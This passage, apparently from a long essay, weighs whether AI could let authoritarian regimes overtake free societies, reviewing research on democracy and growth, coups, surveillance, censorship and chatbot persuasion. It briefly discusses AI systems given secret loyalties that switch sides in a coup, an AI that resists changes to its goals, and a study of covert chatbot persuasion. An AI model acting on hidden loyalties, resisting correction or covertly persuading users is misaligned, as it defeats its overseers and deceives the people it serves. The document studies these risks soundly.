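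Dickens doubts that AI will be widely shared. The best models need supercomputers, the hardware becomes more expensive with each generation, and developers have strong incentives to keep control. Sharing AI widely would also give more people access to dangerous systems, and he thinks the benefits probably don't justify that risk.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a similar dilemma. It borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a free society needs a state strong enough to govern but not strong enough to dominate its citizens. If the government gains too much from AGI, it can become despotic. If private groups gain AGI quickly, the government can lose its authority and its ability to govern. Distributing AI widely guards against despotism but makes it more likely that the government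 will lose control.

In Dickens's other exception, the superintelligence itself protects liberal democracy and refuses any order to violate people's civil liberties. Laws might require developers to let auditors inspect their training process and to train the AI to value liberal democracy. Such laws would have to take effect while the government could still enforce them. This exception therefore also depends on AI progress being slow enough, unless the leading developer takes these steps voluntarily.

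The AI would also have to resist any attempt to change this part of its goals, because otherwise a would-be dictator could remove that part. But then its designers could not fix their mistakes. A permanent instruction to protect liberal democracy could have severe unintended effects, and it could prevent people from adopting a better form of government discovered later. Engineers could ask an obedient AI researcher to design the protective system, but they would have to trust that AI.

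An AI designed to refuse to help dictators would break step 4 in the country that built it, but it would not stop a foreign dictator, whose engineers would leave the refusal out. Under this exception, who wins the race still matters a great deal, because the refusal protects a free society only if its AI comes first or can at least hold off the dictator's.

### Why elites might stop needing citizens

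Dickens describes a sudden seizure of power. Ben Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, describes a slower decline that requires only machines able to do people's work.

Garfinkel begins with the historical record. States have existed for about five thousand years, and dictatorship was the normal form of government until roughly the last two hundred. Social trends that last a couple of centuries can reverse, as the democratic trend in ancient Greece did. If people and states still exist in a thousand years, Garfinkel thinks there is about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies than today. Examples of reversals don't show how common they are, though, and he notes that Christianity and Islam have kept their gains for much longer. One reader suggested staying closer to 50% until someone had counted how often such trends reverse.

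Garfinkel's explanation for the rise of democracy also comes from Acemoglu and Robinson. Elites resist democracy because the majority might vote to take their wealth. They give way when they fear the majority's votes less or its revolts more, and industrialisation had both effects. Governments can divide a landlord's estate among farmers quite easily, but dividing a car factory would wreck it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also gained from having educated workers, so they minded public schools less. Meanwhile, workers gathered in cities, where they could form threatening crowds, and states came to rely on mass armies.

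Automation would undo most of this. Machines could put down protests, and governments would no longer need workers or conscripts, who could then no longer gain leverage by striking or refusing to serve. Elites would also have more to fear from elections, because voters might demand far more redistribution if most people lived on welfare while a few lived on investments. The owners of the machines would gain nothing from educating those voters.

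Von Knebel finds it unlikely that fear of revolt was the main reason elites shared power, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. He finds more evidence that elites did so to meet the needs of war, since European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. But automated armies would remove that motive too, so this explanation does not make the future safer.

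In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion. With sufficiently capable AI and robots, a country's output and military power would no longer depend on its population. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a universal basic income. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

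Goldstein and Salib reply that voters in an existing democracy do not depend on the goodwill of elites. If AI took most people's jobs, demand for redistribution would be widespread, and an elected government could tax AI companies heavily or expropriate them. Rulers of Gulf oil states can ignore their subjects because the state owns the oil and needs few people to sell it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still need its citizens to pay taxes. Norway has a responsive government despite its large oil revenues. But Goldstein and Salib accept that politics could be extremely different if the government owned a single dominant AGI.

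Their reply works as long as an elected government can enforce its tax laws. Norway's police officers and soldiers are citizens who vote. If a company or a president commanded machines that could defeat the police, a parliamentary majority could not collect the tax, as in the situation Dickens describes. The disagreement is mainly about who will control force when human labour loses its value.

It may also become urgent sooner than Garfinkel supposed. He wrote about the next several centuries and cited a survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to be able to do everything people can within about 150 years. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that one or two more years of progress at the current pace would probably produce AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

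### Taking over a free country from inside

A small group could also use AI to seize power deliberately, which Forethought studied in its 2025 work on AI-enabled coups. Davidson set out the main routes in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin:

- **Military coup.** Someone subverts the existing armed forces, for example by gaining control of the software in automated weapons.
- **Self-built force.** A private group builds its own army of AI-controlled weapons. A company that owned robot factories, for example, could start with equipment it already had.
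- **Autocratisation.** An elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks and balances, for instance by replacing reluctant officials with obedient systems.

AI developers could also give a system secret loyalties. An army might then buy an AI that follows its orders for years but sides with someone else during a coup. Davidson lists automated AI research and how fast AI improves as factors in the risk. If AI did most of the research, fewer employees would be able to notice a hidden loyalty.

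Elected leaders have already turned democracies into autocracies without AI. Von Knebel cites a study which found that only a fifth of democracies avert breakdown once they have begun to move toward autocracy. This is compatible with Freedom House's finding that most free countries stayed free over the past two decades, because established free countries seldom begin to move toward autocracy. Such breakdowns are also a problem for the claim that democracies correct their mistakes, because a leader who weakens elections and courts is weakening the means of correction.

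Amodei shares much of this concern. His ranking of threats places democracies with strong AI directly after the Chinese Communist Party, and it also includes AI companies, by implication his own among them. Because AI tools need so few operators, a government could get around the safeguards that now stop it from turning its army and intelligence services on its own people. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, and he wants close scrutiny of autonomous weapons so that a handful of people cannot command a drone army alone. He disagrees with Dickens mainly about whether limits like these can hold.

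So far, the people closest to controlling such systems in the United States are company executives. In November 2026 Amodei said that he constantly stresses in his essays the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objects that nobody voted for the companies' attempt to build machines that replace people. Elected governments can still regulate these companies, but Dickens's argument implies that they must do so before any company has a superintelligence.

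### The three positions on the six steps

Dickens rejects the underlying assumption that a free society that wins the race will still be free afterwards, so he does not need to reject any particular step in the argument. If he is right, a free country could keep a foreign dictatorship from dominating the world economy, then dominate it under its own dictator.

| Step | A poorer regime can overtake | Free societies stay ahead | The starting regime matters little |
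|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI makes political control cheap | Yes | Unsure: Amodei says yes, Goldstein and Salib cannot tell | Yes |
| 2. The ruler spends heavily on AI for years | Yes | Unsure | Unsure, and it may not be necessary |
| 3. The regime gets superintelligence first or soon after its rivals | Yes | No, if democracies protect their lead | Unsure: either side might |
| 4. The superintelligence obeys the ruler | Yes | Unsure | Yes for whoever controls it, unless its designers make it refuse |
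| 5. The economic handicap stops mattering | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |
| 6. The regime comes to produce most of the world's output | Yes | No | Unsure: a dictator from a formerly free country might do so instead |

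## How large the economic handicap of authoritarian rule is

Economists estimate the economic handicap mainly from countries that switched between dictatorship and democracy, because simply comparing rich and poor countries would also capture the effects of other causes, such as a late start. The best-known estimate is that democracy eventually raises output per person by about 20 percent. Newer methods give much smaller figures, and one set of results suggests that democracy lowers output.

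### What countries gain by becoming democratic

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* that 25 years after a country becomes democratic, its GDP per person (gross domestic product, the value of what an economy produces in a year) is about 20 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. They identified 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it among 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, counting a country as democratic only if several sources agreed.

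A 20 percent difference in output over 25 years works out to about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year (1.0073^25 ≈ 1.2). If a democracy grew 3 percent a year, an otherwise identical dictatorship would grow about 2.3 percent. But in the main model, democracy lifts output to a higher level over a few decades, and after that the two countries grow at the same rate.

The main difficulty in measuring democracy's effect on output is that countries tend to become democratic just after a slump. A researcher who ignored this could mistake the slump, or the recovery from it, for an effect of democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore adjusted for each country's output in the previous four years, for permanent differences between countries, such as geography, and for shocks that hit every country in the same year.

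In their preferred model, democracy adds 0.787 percent to output per person in the first year. The coefficients on the four earlier years of output sum to 0.963, so most of each gain carries over and new gains pile on top. The long-run effect is

0.787 / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21 percent

with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 35 percent. Two other methods gave similar answers. One gave more weight to dictatorships that had looked about as likely to democratise as the countries that did. The other used waves of democratisation in a region, which affect a country's politics for reasons that mostly lie outside its own economy. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* also drew support from *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019), which corrected estimates of this kind for a known statistical bias and arrived at about 25 percent.

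However, the preferred model assumes that all countries share the same underlying growth trend. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, dropped that assumption because countries differ in how much they benefit from new technology. They used the same data, limited to the 148 countries with long enough records. The original method still gave an effect of 21.5 percent, but their own methods gave 4 to 6 percent, and those estimates were at best marginally significant.

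The first-year effect hardly changed, but the gains accumulated for a shorter time. In one of Pesaran and Smith's versions, a country closes 16 percent of the gap to its own long-run path each year, compared with less than 4 percent in the original model. The total gain becomes 0.947 / 0.164, or about 5.8 percent.

This method treats differences between countries more realistically but requires more from the data, and its margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 13 percent. That overlaps with the lower part of the original range. Together, the two results seem to support a handicap of between 5 and 20 percent of output per person.

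### What countries lose when democracy collapses

Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2025), in *Democracy in Decline*, studied the opposite change, counting 54 collapses of democracy between 1999 and 2023. They used the countries that stayed democratic to identify common movements in income, such as those caused by world booms and the spread of technology. They then estimated how far income in each collapsed democracy departed from the path those movements would predict.

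Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt found that the collapse of a democracy reduced income per person by 1 to 2 percent on average. By most of their definitions, the loss was hard to detect in the first years but reached 4 to 6 percent after two decades. Using the same method, they had earlier found that countries gain about 10 percent after 20 to 30 years of democracy. The loss may look smaller than this gain partly because countries whose democracies collapsed had spent an average of only 11 or 12 years under autocracy.

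Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt also examined the parts of democracy separately. Losing free and fair elections accounted for most of the harm, reducing income by 1 to 2.5 percent on average. They found no consistent effect on income when courts or legislatures lost their power to constrain the government, or when people lost freedom of expression. This fits poorly with Shultz's Cold War argument, which rested on the free flow of ideas.

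Governments that ended free elections tended to cut spending on education and social support. That fits Goldstein and Salib's point that a ruler who depends on a few supporters has little reason to pay for public goods. Worse schooling takes a long time to reduce output, which would explain why the loss grows slowly.

Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt call part of their results "merely indicative", and many versions of their estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. An economic loss of a few percent after twenty years would do little to deter a leader who wanted to dismantle a rich democracy. Boese-Schlosser, Desbordes and colleagues found in *The Economic Consequences of Democratic Backsliding* that US states where democracy weakened between 2000 and 2023 did not systematically become poorer, although inequality rose. Those states still had federal courts and a national market,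 so they are only a rough guide to what would happen if the whole country became authoritarian.

### Evidence against a general handicap

*The Curse of Democracy* (Narita and Sudo, 2021) found that democracy has slowed growth in this century. The study used historical facts that affect how democratic a country is today but should not affect its recent growth in any other way. One was the death rate among early European settlers. Europeans stayed and built institutions that protected their own liberties where few settlers died, but mostly set up systems to extract wealth where many did.

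All five historical measures in one study linked more democracy to slower growth from 2001 to 2019. An increase in democracy about as large as the difference between Mozambique and Mexico reduced growth by roughly 2 percentage points a year, apparently through lower investment and trade. The study found no such effect for 1980 to 2000.

Narita and Sudo's results imply that authoritarian rule has recently been an economic advantage, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. They put the political difference between China and the United States at three times that between Mozambique and Mexico, which implies that American institutions would have lowered China's growth by about 6 percentage points a year. That would account for most of the gap between the two countries' growth rates in that period and leave little to be explained by China's low starting point or the technology it could import.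 Narita and Sudo also acknowledge that none of their historical measures is ideal. In addition, the 2008 financial crisis hit rich democracies especially hard.

Perhaps only some dictatorships grow more slowly than democracies. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) separated personalist regimes, in which one person or a small elite holds power, from autocracies in which a party, a legislature or the army constrains the ruler. From 1961 to 2010, average growth was 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in constrained autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist regimes. After adjusting for differences between countries, they found no reliable gap between constrained autocracies and democracies. Whenever they did find slower growth under autocracy, it was in personalist regimes.

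That pattern depends on how one measures personal rule. Only two of Blattman and colleagues' six measures showed a clear penalty, and the measures often conflict, even on whether Mao's rule was personalist. There are still good reasons to expect a penalty, since investors have little protection from a ruler nobody can restrain, and subordinates tell him what he wants to hear. This matters for China because, as Blattman and colleagues point out, Xi Jinping has systematically removed the checks on earlier leaders, but their data end in 2010, before he took power.

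The evidence on innovation is just as mixed, although many people expected this to be free societies' clearest advantage. Von Knebel cites a study of 132 countries over 37 years in which autocracies were generally less innovative, and two other studies that found no link. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt found no fall in research spending, patents or productivity after free elections ended, but they had data for only one to two dozen of the affected countries. In one comparison by Blattman and colleagues, constrained autocracies were slightly more productive than democracies, but personalist ones had no such advantage.

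Patent counts and research budgets are also poor measures of research quality. They cannot show whether a regime's scientists would pursue, or even think of, an idea that embarrassed an official. The evidence therefore does not rule out a weakness in frontier research, but it gives no reason to assume a large one.

### Growth miracles, disasters and inflated figures

Averages also hide how much dictatorships differ from one another. The political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen, in *Playing the long game*, notes that autocracies dominate the lists of the fastest-growing countries over a decade. But for every success like China there is at least one failure like Zimbabwe or Venezuela, and he finds no democracy that has done as badly. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* reports the same wide spread in data from more than 180 states going back to 1789. Economies grew faster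 under single-party regimes than under monarchies and personalist regimes.

The spread exists within countries too. China's boom followed decades of stagnation and the mass starvation of Mao's Great Leap Forward. Knutsen thinks this happens because an autocrat who can push through an unpopular but useful reform can push through a ruinous one just as easily. His advisers may be too frightened to object, and a new leader can abruptly reverse his policies. Democratic politicians get less done, which Knutsen thinks is mostly good because the limits on them also stop them from doing the worst things.

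Some authoritarian governments that reported very fast growth exaggerated it. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the growth that governments reported with satellite records of light at night. Towns and roads usually become brighter as an economy grows, and governments cannot alter the satellite data.

Suppose that 10 percent more light usually goes with 3 percent more reported GDP in democracies but 4 percent more in autocracies. Either the autocracies' economies produce more for each unit of light, or their governments exaggerate. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, which covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, differences in development or economic structure did not explain the gap. The gap was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer checks, which suggests exaggeration.

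Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true 2 percent becomes a reported 2.7 percent. After twenty years at these rates, a government would report an economy about 15 percent larger than the real one. In a Harris School of Public Policy Q&A, Martinez said that five of the twenty fastest-growing economies of the period were democracies by official figures, compared with ten by the corrected figures.

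If dictatorships exaggerate their output, studies that rely on official figures will underestimate how much dictatorship harms the economy. Knutsen gives this as one reason to think the benefit of democracy is larger than many studies find.

### China against the United States and its allies

China's total output is enormous, although the country is poor per person. Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* gives International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections of 2026 output as $31.8 trillion for the United States and about $20.7 trillion for China, at market exchange rates. Many things cost less in China, so economists also compare output at purchasing power parity, which values the same goods at the same price everywhere. By that measure, China's output is $11.7 trillion larger than that of the United States, according to Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026), which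 also uses IMF projections.

The table adds output per person, based on populations of about 1.4 billion in China and 340 million in the United States. It also adds research spending, assuming that China spends about 2.8 percent of its output on research and development and the United States about 3.5 percent. These shares are close to those in recent official statistics.

| | United States | China | China relative to the United States |
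|---|---|---|---|
| Total output, market exchange rates | $31.8 trillion | $20.7 trillion | 65% |
| Total output, purchasing power | $31.8 trillion | $43.5 trillion | 137% |
| Output per person, market exchange rates | $94,000 | $15,000 | 16% |
| Output per person, purchasing power | $94,000 | $31,000 | 33% |
| Research spending, market exchange rates | $1.1 trillion | $0.6 trillion | about half |
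| Research spending, purchasing power | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | about equal |

Purchasing power is the better guide to how many engineers, builders and power-station workers China can hire, because it pays them at Chinese prices. Market exchange rates matter more for foreign machinery, which it buys at world prices. By either measure, China is a much stronger rival than the Soviet Union, whose economy was at most about half as large as America's.

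China's economic disadvantage is larger when America's allies are counted. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce somewhat more than the United States at market exchange rates. China's economy is a little under a third the size of theirs and America's combined, and the group also spends far more on research. This combined advantage matters only if the allies act together, as Amodei's coalition would require.

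China's lead in growth is also uncertain. Statistics Times reports projected 2026 growth of 4.16 percent for China and 2.10 percent for the United States. If those rates continued and exchange rates kept pace with prices, China would match American output at market rates in about 21 years. If China overstated its growth by the 35 percent that Martinez found for the average autocracy, its true rate would be about 3.1 percent, and catching up would take about 45 years. China's exaggeration may differ from the average, but even a moderate amount would mean that catching up takes much longer.

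Authoritarian rule explains only a small part of the income gap between China and America. If China's output per person were 20 percent higher, its economy would be 78 percent the size of America's at market exchange rates, rather than 65 percent, but its output per person would still be less than a fifth of America's. Other causes include how poor China was when its reforms began. Some of these causes may themselves be political, since Mao's policies did a great deal to keep the country poor.

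### Why an average says little about China

China was a dictatorship throughout the half-century that Acemoglu and colleagues studied, so it provides no before-and-after comparison. In Pesaran and Smith's sample, 75 of the 148 countries never changed regime. The standard methods apply the average effect to such countries anyway, which Pesaran and Smith call a strong assumption that is difficult to test.

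The average effect is also small compared with the differences in growth between countries. In Pesaran and Smith's data for 157 countries from 1950 to 2019, average growth per person ranged from −2.3 to 6.7 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If democracies and dictatorships each had that standard deviation, and democracies grew 0.7 points faster on average, a randomly chosen dictatorship would still outgrow a randomly chosen democracy more than a third of the time.

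A country ruined by its dictator, like Zimbabwe, will never compete to build superintelligence. Only large authoritarian states that have already done unusually well could attempt to overtake the free world, so the record of the average dictatorship probably makes them look weaker than they are. But their success may not continue, because the same concentration of power that allowed Deng's reforms in China had earlier allowed the Great Leap Forward.

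### A slow drag and a risk of disaster

Authoritarian rule therefore gradually lowers output per person, probably by 5 to 20 percent after a few decades, and raises the risk of disaster. None of these studies identifies an income level that authoritarian countries cannot exceed. Singapore, which Blattman and colleagues count as a constrained autocracy, is richer per person than most democracies, although a trading city is a poor model for a country of 1.4 billion people.

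If a regime doubled its output every year while its rival grew 3 percent, a 20 percent handicap would add only a little over three months to the time it needed to catch up, and a 5 percent handicap would add less than one month. The handicap matters more before that growth begins, while the regime still has to pay for AI out of ordinary output.

The risk of disaster grows with the length of the contest. Suppose a regime has a 3 percent chance each year of a crisis that wrecks its AI programme. The risk is then about 2 percent over nine months and 26 percent over ten years. A regime that expects to win slowly has to avoid serious mistakes for a long time, with few people able to tell the ruler when he is making one. This weakness would remain even if the average dictatorship grew as fast as the average democracy.

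The most useful check on these estimates would be to apply Pesaran and Smith's methods to data after 2010, using satellite measurements instead of official GDP. If the effect of democracy stayed near 5 percent, the older figure of 20 percent would seem to result from the shared-trend assumption. If the effect rose, dishonest statistics would probably have hidden part of the handicap. Narita and Sudo's result needs the same satellite-based correction, because their growth figures come from the IMF, which relies largely on what governments report.

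China's own growth will provide further evidence. If its productivity growth falls well behind that of other countries at a similar income level as Xi's personal power grows, that would support the view that concentrating power in one leader does additional economic harm, and suggest a larger handicap than the average implies. If China instead approached American output per person while keeping one-party rule, that would largely refute the claim that a large modern economy needs political freedom.

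## Whether AI makes political control cheap, and what control costs

The argument that a poorer regime could overtake free societies begins with the claim that AI makes political control cheap. Control is expensive now. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, by the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026), cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan (about $199 billion) on "stability maintenance" (roughly, public security) in 2019. That was more than the official military budget of 1.19 trillion yuan.

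That was about 1.3 percent of China's output, so keeping order for free would not make the government much richer. The saving would still help a ruler pay for AI, since it equals about half of China's spending on research and development. But dictators want AI mainly to keep themselves safe. Law thinks it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced China's security costs.

### Identifying and tracking people

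Face recognition is the most mature of these tools. Software turns each face a camera records into a set of numbers and compares them with those from photographs on file. If the police already have a suspect, they can follow that person across a city without sending anyone.

Free countries use similar tools, so one that became authoritarian would already have much of the equipment. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Russia's Sfera, British police vans with live face recognition, and an American network of number-plate cameras. They found the features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between regimes. For example, governments reused administrative records for policing, and the people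 responsible for checking the systems' output did not do so properly.

Even accurate identification does not guarantee compliance. Iran installed cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but as Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) recount in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, women kept appearing in public without the required coverings. Cameras can identify many offenders quickly, but someone still has to punish them, which becomes difficult when they are a large part of the population.

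Police forces now use these systems mostly to find particular people. The projected next stage is AI that tracks everyone constantly and interprets the footage, such as the drone swarms Amodei fears.

### Police AI and protest in China

The best evidence on whether surveillance AI reduces unrest comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They combined three kinds of records from China:

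- **Unrest.** A global database of news reports gave them 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.
- **Police purchases.** Among nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, they found 28,023 between public security agencies and face-recognition companies. Under one of these, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.
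- **Software.** They collected the products that 7,837 face-recognition companies had registered with the government, along with the companies' export deals.

When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest.

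But a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for software, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather, which affects whether a crowd gathers and which local officials cannot control. An algorithm chose the combinations of thunder, rain, visibility and other conditions that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Purchases also rose after the unrest that these conditions predicted, and the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

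Whether the purchases worked is harder to establish. Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how weather that favours protest affected unrest in prefectures with different amounts of police AI. A one-unit rise in their weather measure increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations where police had an average stock of AI, and by 0.69, about a quarter less, where the stock was one standard deviation larger. The weather's effect was about half as large where police had bought high-resolution cameras as well as AI, but cameras alone made no difference.

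AI that hospitals, schools and public banks bought did not have this effect, which makes it less likely that the quieter prefectures were quiet simply because they were richer or better run. But Beraja and colleagues could not assign police AI at random, and a police force that buys a lot of it may also recruit more informers or jail more organisers. The result is also statistically weak in the simplest version of the analysis, though stronger when they adjust for population.

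Police departments hired significantly fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is the most direct evidence that AI saves labour in political control. It does not show that total spending fell, because software, cameras and analysts also cost money.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their data on local protests also cover only some of the threats a ruler fears. A march over unpaid wages in a provincial city seldom threatens the national leadership, while a plot among generals does but would not appear in the data.

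### How police contracts helped the AI industry

Beraja and colleagues also studied how the contracts affected the companies that won them. They focused on companies whose first government contract came from police in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after winning the contract, these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 49 percent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers, such as shops. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts.

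Political connections could also explain this, since a company that wins police work during unrest may have friends in the local government. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared these companies with others that won contracts from non-police agencies in places with as much unrest. In most versions of the comparison, the police contracts still led to significantly more software. They also roughly tripled the chance that a company would start exporting.

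One likely reason is that the police have a great deal of footage of many faces from many angles, which helps improve face-recognition software. Beraja's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Governments*, compare companies by where they got their first police contract. Over three years, companies whose first contract was in a place with many advanced cameras released about two more commercial products than those whose first contract was in a place with few.

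In this industry, repression and innovation reinforced each other. Unrest led the police to buy AI, the purchases helped companies improve their products, and better products made the next protest easier to prevent. The demand for control funded the technology, whereas Shultz had expected rulers to have to choose between the two. Companies without contracts do not seem to have suffered, and some may have benefited.

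We can learn much less from this evidence about superintelligence. Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as mostly small inventions, and they could not tell whether the contracts drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI. Footage of pedestrians is not much help in training a system to do research. Police spending on chips, data centres and engineers could still support the wider industry, but nobody has measured by how much.

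### Predicting who will rebel

Finding an unknown plotter is much harder than following a known one. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain why with the arithmetic of rare events.

Suppose that a city has 1 million people, of whom 100 are plotting against the government, and that the police have a detector that is 99 percent accurate for plotters and innocent people alike. It flags 99 of the 100 plotters. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 innocent people, which is 9,999. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is therefore

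99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1 percent

The detector is right about 99 percent of the people it examines, but wrong about 99 percent of the people it flags.

The police can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the detector flags anyone, but then they miss more plotters. The first row below is for the detector just described, and the other two use made-up error rates to show the trade-off.

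| Detector setting | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 99% of plotters and 1% of innocents | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| Flags 80% of plotters and 0.1% of innocents | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Flags 50% of plotters and 0.01% of innocents | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in arguing that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, because the police can test people twice. If they gave a second test, equally accurate but with unrelated errors, to everyone the first detector had flagged, about 98 plotters and 100 innocent people would remain suspects, so roughly half of the suspects would be guilty.

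The result depends heavily on whether the two tests' errors are unrelated. If both tests relied on the same phone records, a journalist who often called dissidents would be flagged by both. A human investigation is a better second test because it brings in new information, but it takes time. If each case took an officer one day, the 10,098 people flagged would occupy about 40 officers for a year, and a city of a million people could staff that. If the detector ran every week and flagged different people each time, investigating them all would require about 2,000 officers.

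AI could eventually do these investigations too. According to leaked documents that Law describes, the surveillance systems that China exports currently flag suspicious internet users automatically, and human analysts then review the alerts. An AI agent that could read a suspect's messages, check their bank records and compare their story with their movements would make the second test cheap. Making prediction cheap therefore depends more on automating investigations than on flagging suspects more accurately.

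### Threshold whiplash

False alarms also hurt rulers politically, because innocent people who get into trouble resent it and learn that obedience does not protect them. Anastasopoulos and Lian think this traps rulers in a cycle they call "threshold whiplash". Local officials fear blame for any protest, so they set their systems to flag too many people. Anger builds until the central government abruptly loosens the rules, and the tightening begins again at the next sensitive moment.

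Their main example is China's health code, a phone app the government used during the COVID-19 pandemic to give each person a green, yellow or red status. A red code could stop someone from travelling or even leaving home. Many people received red codes without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to keep bank customers from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. That November, people in several cities demonstrated against the lockdowns with blank sheets of paper, and in early December the government lifted most restrictions.

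This is weak evidence about AI used to find plotters. The health code tracked infection risk, and the restrictions would have angered people even if every code had been correct. The economy was also suffering. And the regime kept control throughout, dropping the lockdowns and then detaining or pressuring some of the protesters.

How much false alarms matter to a regime also depends on how cruel it is. A government willing to imprison 10,000 innocent people to catch 99 plotters may not consider the detector a failure. Stalin stayed in power until his death even though his police arrested enormous numbers of innocent people.

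Mild punishments may not provoke much anger. Few people will protest over a missing post, though a mistaken arrest can turn a family against the government. *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) draws on research suggesting that people get used to censorship when it also removes a lot of non-political material. Slowing access to a website, or burying criticism under friendly posts, is also less likely to cause a backlash than open threats.

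### Censorship and the authoritarian data problem

Censorship in China already relies heavily on AI. The country had more than a billion internet users by 2023, far too many for human censors to monitor alone. In September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who joked about it in a private message to a colleague. The message disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it. A separate paper also called *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) examines an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells. According to Law, human reviewers still make the final decision in ambiguous cases.

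Repression makes these systems harder to build. Software learns to recognise dangerous posts from examples, but people who fear punishment stay silent or use puns and coded phrases. Greater repression therefore leaves the software with less information about what people think, which the political scientist Eddie Yang calls the authoritarian data problem.

Yang tested the idea on 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, as Henry Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. He scored the posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect sensitive content. Training on more censored posts barely improved the accuracy of the censorship software. Training on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly. In a later summary, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian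 Control*, Yang adds that accuracy falls as repression increases, above all during political crises, when the ruler most needs the software.

Free countries threaten a totalitarian regime in Caplan's dilemma by offering its officials a better example, but in Yang's experiment they also supply uncensored speech that helps its censorship work. A regime that came to dominate the world would remove the threat, but it might also lose that speech as a source of data.

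Data also flow the other way, according to *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023). AI companies in democracies train their models on text from censored countries, which can bias the models towards the censors' point of view. Fortune (2026) reports an audit that tested several GPT and Claude models with 6,051 prompts covering 37 countries. The models tended to describe countries with little press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. A government can thus influence the answers its citizens get from foreign AI without building any AI itself. The Journal of Democracy's summary of Yang and Roberts's article concludes that autocracies have the advantage in this exchange.

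Yang does not think more computing power or data will solve the problem, but his experiment predates the current generation of AI. Modern language models learn from text from all over the world and are much better at working out what a coded phrase means from its context. They should censor better than the software he tested, although nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them.

Better analysis of what people say would still not reveal opinions they never express, but a ruler may not need to know those opinions. One reader replied to Farrell that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 by relying on reports from local officials and informers, and has survived several disasters of its own making. Bad information makes surprises more likely, but a regime can survive them if its police and army remain loyal.

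### Changing people's minds

A ruler whose people sincerely supported him would need fewer police. Chatbots seem well suited to producing such support because they can tailor an argument to each listener and continue the conversation indefinitely.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 American voters. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

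The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on a broader three-question scale was small but detectable. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

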